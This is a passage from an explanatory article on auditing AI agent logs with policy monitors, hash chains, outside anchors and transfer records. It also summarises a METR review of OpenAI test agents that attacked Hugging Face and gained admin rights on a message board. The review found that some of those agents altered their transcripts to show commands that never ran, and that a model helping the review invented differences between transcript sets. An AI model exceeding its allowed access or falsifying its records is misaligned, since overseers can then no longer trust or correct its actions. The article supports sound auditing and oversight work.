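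| Transfers of €550 to courier-18 on that day | recipient-cap | Violation |

In the fourth row, the gap comes after the refund, so the lost events can't include the payment that would have justified it. Without position numbers, the auditor wouldn't know about the gap and would wrongly treat the second and fifth rows as compliant.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also gives an audit three possible outcomes. It calls the third "undecidable", meaning that the record lacks the answer, not that no algorithm exists. The paper proves that if a field that a policy requires is missing from every relevant step, nobody can decide the policy from that record, however many events it contains. The proof assumes that every verdict needs the field, but under a real policy some verdicts may not. For example, a log without account numbers usually isn't enough to decide refund-account,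 but a refund for an order that nobody paid for is a violation whichever account receives it.

### Approvals in recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing benchmark runs through MonPoly to find out how much auditing such records can support. Each of the five general rules they used requires an approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. Since these runs contain no approvals, the rules flag every risky action, as the type rule for money transfers did.

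The researchers then searched the users' messages for approvals. The search included τ-bench and STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

An AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires later approval doesn't fit the benchmark. When a log lacks approvals, an auditor should check whether the user could have given them before concluding that the recorder lost them.

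Users in τ-bench approve actions in ordinary sentences, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. An extractor would therefore have to recognise "yes, go ahead" as an approval and connect it to the right order and amount. The shop can avoid this by having the customer confirm each refund with a button that creates its own event.

None of the three attack collections in the study (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge) contains real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. These tests show that MonPoly handles such rules, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

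### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues list five things that an auditor has to establish, each of which can fail while the others hold:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a refund but not its account. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the gate refused the first attempt and a manager approved the second. |
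| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log lacks a field that the policy compares. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the refund agent but not the agent that delegated the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with database access can edit it. |

Nian and colleagues support their case with two sets of measurements. The first comes from a program that scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not measure auditability directly, but argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did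 not replay or inspect any logs.

Aegis is a gate that checks each tool call and writes a signed record of it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would hardly notice the addition. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

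Nian and colleagues also consider what an auditor can do when the log is lost. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which the auditor can later use to estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the tokens correctly. The developer has to add the signal beforehand, and the method can't recover the record of a refund or check whether the agents followed a policy.

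### Hash chains and outside anchors

Changing paypal-9497 to card-5512 in one event would remove the evidence of a refund-account violation. A hash chain makes such a change detectable:

1. The recorder starts with a fixed value *h*₀.
2. For each event *e*ᵢ, it computes *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where H is a hash function, and stores *h*ᵢ next to the event.
3. The auditor recomputes all the hashes in order. If somebody has changed event 6, the new *h*₆ differs from the stored one.

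Each hash depends on the one before it, so deleting or swapping events in the middle also causes a mismatch. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can change event 6 and then recompute every hash from *h*₆ onwards. They can also delete the last ten events, because what remains is still a valid chain.

Outside anchoring protects against both:

1. Every hour, the recorder sends the latest position number and hash to an organisation that the shop doesn't control.
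2. That organisation stores them with its own timestamp.
3. The auditor recomputes the chain and compares it with the stored hashes.

Suppose the refund happened at 13:40 and the recorder sent a hash at 14:00. If an employee changes the refund event at 15:00, the recomputed hash for 14:00 no longer matches the outside copy. A change at 13:50 would go unnoticed, so the interval between anchors limits how long someone can edit an event without being detected.

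A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a signed log is not enough if the shop itself is under suspicion, because the shop holds the signing key and can sign a rewritten log. An outside anchor would reveal the change.

None of these methods can show that the log is complete or that its entries were accurate when recorded. If the agent sends a refund through an unrecorded shell command, the log has no entry for the refund, but every hash is still correct. The hashes are also correct if the recorder logged the wrong account.

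The auditor needs a second source to find events that the agent's recorder never logged. For example, the auditor can compare the shop's log with the payment service's monthly statement. If the statement lists 412 refunds and the log lists 409, the auditor can look up the three missing transactions. Reads of customer records have no second source unless the database keeps its own access log.

### Compaction, memory and rollback

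A log of tool calls also omits changes to what the model has in front of it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, study the harness, the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness assembles each prompt, runs the tools, and moves information between the prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They propose a record for each of eight kinds of transfer. Four of them could cause trouble for the shop:

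| Transfer | Possible failure | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction, which replaces older parts of the prompt with a summary | The summary drops the customer's request to refund only one item. | The identifiers and user instructions before and after, and a hash of the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves key-4f9a and sends it to someone in a later session. | The source of the saved text, how far to trust it, and who saved it |
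| Rollback, which restores an earlier state | The history no longer contains a refund, but the money has gone. | The restored versions, and the outside effects that remain |
| Delegation to another agent | The second agent gets the order number but not the identity of the authenticated customer. | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |

Researchers have observed these failures in tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another study they cite, a rollback removed text from the conversation, but the model's server kept data it had computed from that text. This leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

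A rollback must not affect the monitor's store of past events. If the harness deletes the first refund of T901 from the history and the monitor reads only that history, a second refund looks like the first. An agent might also reuse a manager's single approval after a rollback, so the shop has to count how many times the agent has used each approval and store the count where a rollback can't reset it.

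Shah and Kathrotia's records form a hash chain and contain source labels, checks, approvals and timestamps. They cite the replay by Kekatos and colleagues as evidence that existing logs lack the last two. To test their own format, they used 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a planted fault:

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Origin of fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording software activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
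| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with a model checking summaries | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the new format, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them. A log of tool calls could never reveal data left on a server. The results show which faults need additional records, but not how common those faults are. Shah and Kathrotia say their format still needs broader tests with live agents in production.

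The time and storage overhead is small. Writing the record and running the exact checks took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers, and 82 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so a session with 1,000 transfers would need about half a megabyte, plus space for the full texts. Shah and Kathrotia leave two problems open: an attacker may steer the agent to a channel that nobody logs, or flood the log with events.

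### The audit, step by step

An audit of the shop's September log could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the policy version.** The auditor stores a copy of each policy that was in force, with its dates, and settles ambiguous cases in writing. For same-customer, this includes what happens when a second customer authenticates.
2. **Test the policy on seeded violations.** The auditor copies real sessions and changes one value in each, such as the account in a refund. The monitor should flag the changed copies and clear the originals that comply.
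3. **Replay the log.** For single-refund and recipient-cap, the monitor has to read all sessions as one trace. Sessions that the parser can't read count as inconclusive. A benchmark study can leave such sessions out, as Kekatos and colleagues did with 96 runs that had no readable tool calls, but an audit that did so would be ignoring possible violations.
4. **Inspect the witness events.** These are the events that together prove the violation. For single-refund, they are the two refunds. For refund-account, they are the refund and every payment for the same order. The auditor compares them with the original text of the calls.
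5. **Classify the causes.** An alarm may come from a real violation, an extraction error, a missing record or a badly written policy.
6. **Correct the extractor or the policy.** If the shop changes what the policy means, the old violations remain violations of the old version.
7. **Rerun everything.** The auditor replays the whole log, not just the sessions with alarms, and lists every verdict that has changed.

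Kekatos and colleagues had to go through the last three steps themselves. Their extractor identified approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", so it also counted calls to unrelated Slack tools, whose names contain that string. It also mistook some read-only tools for approvals or payments. After the researchers corrected both errors and reran the replay, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

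The first error hid violations, so nobody could have found it by looking only at alarms. This is why the seeded violations in step 2 matter and why the rerun has to include the silent sessions. An auditor who corrects an extractor after seeing the results may also fit it too closely to that log. Checking the corrected version on a month that nobody has examined would reveal this overfitting.

Comparing a monitor's results with those of a second monitor can reveal programming errors in the first. On the STAC attacks, Kekatos and colleagues' own program flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu. As with C-Trace, this agreement doesn't rule out extraction errors.

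### How many alarms are real

Suppose the log contains 100,000 sessions, 100 of which include a violation. The monitor detects 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions:

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998
- All alarms: 2,097, of which 99, or 4.7%, are real

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 350 hours. Compliant sessions outnumber violations by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Reducing it helps more than any further improvement in detection could:

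| Compliant sessions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

If the five general rules performed on this log as they did on AgentDojo, they would raise more than 29,000 false alarms and about 70 real ones. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules to select sessions for human review, not to block calls.

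False alarms from a monitor that compares values tend to have a few common causes. For example, an extractor that fails to remove the "#" from order numbers may cause hundreds of refund-account alarms. The auditor should therefore classify a random sample of perhaps 100 alarms first, correct the most frequent cause and rerun the monitor before reading the rest.

The auditor can also check sessions directly, without a monitor. Suppose people review 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no violation. If a fraction *p* of all sessions contained a violation, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 0.1%. In a log of 100,000 sessions, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 violations, as many as in the example above. To lower the limit to 0.01%, people would have to review about 30,000 sessions.

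The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every violation they read, and that they can do so from a single session. If the agent refunds T901 in one session and again in another, each session looks harmless on its own, so for single-refund the auditor should sample transactions instead of sessions.

Random sampling is a poor way to measure how many violations the monitor misses. In the example, one of the 97,903 sessions without an alarm contains a violation, and a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including it. Testing the monitor on deliberately planted violations is more efficient. If it detects all of 299 randomly chosen ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of violations of that kind. The result doesn't extend to kinds of violation that the auditor didn't plant.

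### How long to keep the log

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Article 19). The same minimum applies to an organisation that uses the system (Article 26). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. The Act does not prescribe a general log format, so a company could meet the six-month minimum with logs that can't support a replay.

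Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the rules for high-risk systems would start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, given in the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop can't rely on the Act as its reason for keeping logs.

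The shop's policies determine how long it has to keep its log entries. If the payment service accepts refunds for 180 days and the shop audits its logs every three months, refund-account requires the shop to keep each payment event for about nine months.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what a purpose requires, forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary, and in many cases gives people a right to have it erased. Exceptions cover data that a company needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. The shop may have to keep its payment records for tax purposes, but this doesn't justify keeping every customer message.

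Storing keyed hashes instead of card numbers and email addresses reduces the conflict, but the hashes remain personal data as long as the shop can connect them to a customer. The original messages are harder to deal with. Their text isn't needed for monitoring once the shop has extracted the values, but an auditor needs it to correct an extraction error and rerun the replay. One compromise is to keep the messages encrypted until after the next audit and then delete them.

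Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain, because deleting an event breaks it. The shop can prevent this with a separate encryption key for each customer:

1. The recorder encrypts the customer's data with that customer's key and includes only the encrypted version in the chain.
2. When the customer requests erasure, the shop deletes her key.
3. The encrypted data stay in the log, so all the hashes still match, but nobody can read the contents.

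Whether this satisfies the law depends on details such as whether other copies of the key or the data exist. After the erasure, a replay of her sessions may be inconclusive. If the shop has already audited the sessions, it can keep the verdict and the policy version without the underlying data.

### A review of a real incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an audit of logs that no one had prepared for the purpose. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

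The reviewers worked with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They could check the two sources against each other, and they reconstructed who had done what by tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts for the review, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the known attack. During the review, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for any use of the message board. The two sets partly overlap.

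The reviewers checked how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so the recorded actions covered only a little over 90%. The shop could run the same test by drawing 100 refunds from the payment service's statement and looking for each in the agent's log.

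The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls, which the reviewers used to check their method. The estimated times are enough to follow an attack over several days, but a refund and a payment a few seconds apart might end up in the wrong order.

The records were also not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced some commands with others, so the transcript showed a command that had not run. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious experiments. The reviewers found no successful deletion of messages but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator rights on the message board's servers by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. A hash of the messages anchored outside those servers before the 19th would have let the reviewers check whether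 anyone had changed the earlier messages.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for the three reviewers to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts and checked some of its work by hand. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading account.

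METR had to answer questions about the agents' reasoning and cooperation, which cannot be answered by comparing values. An auditor could use a deterministic monitor for narrower questions, such as which transcripts contain a connection to a Hugging Face address. The monitor would apply the same test to every transcript and return the events that triggered each alarm.
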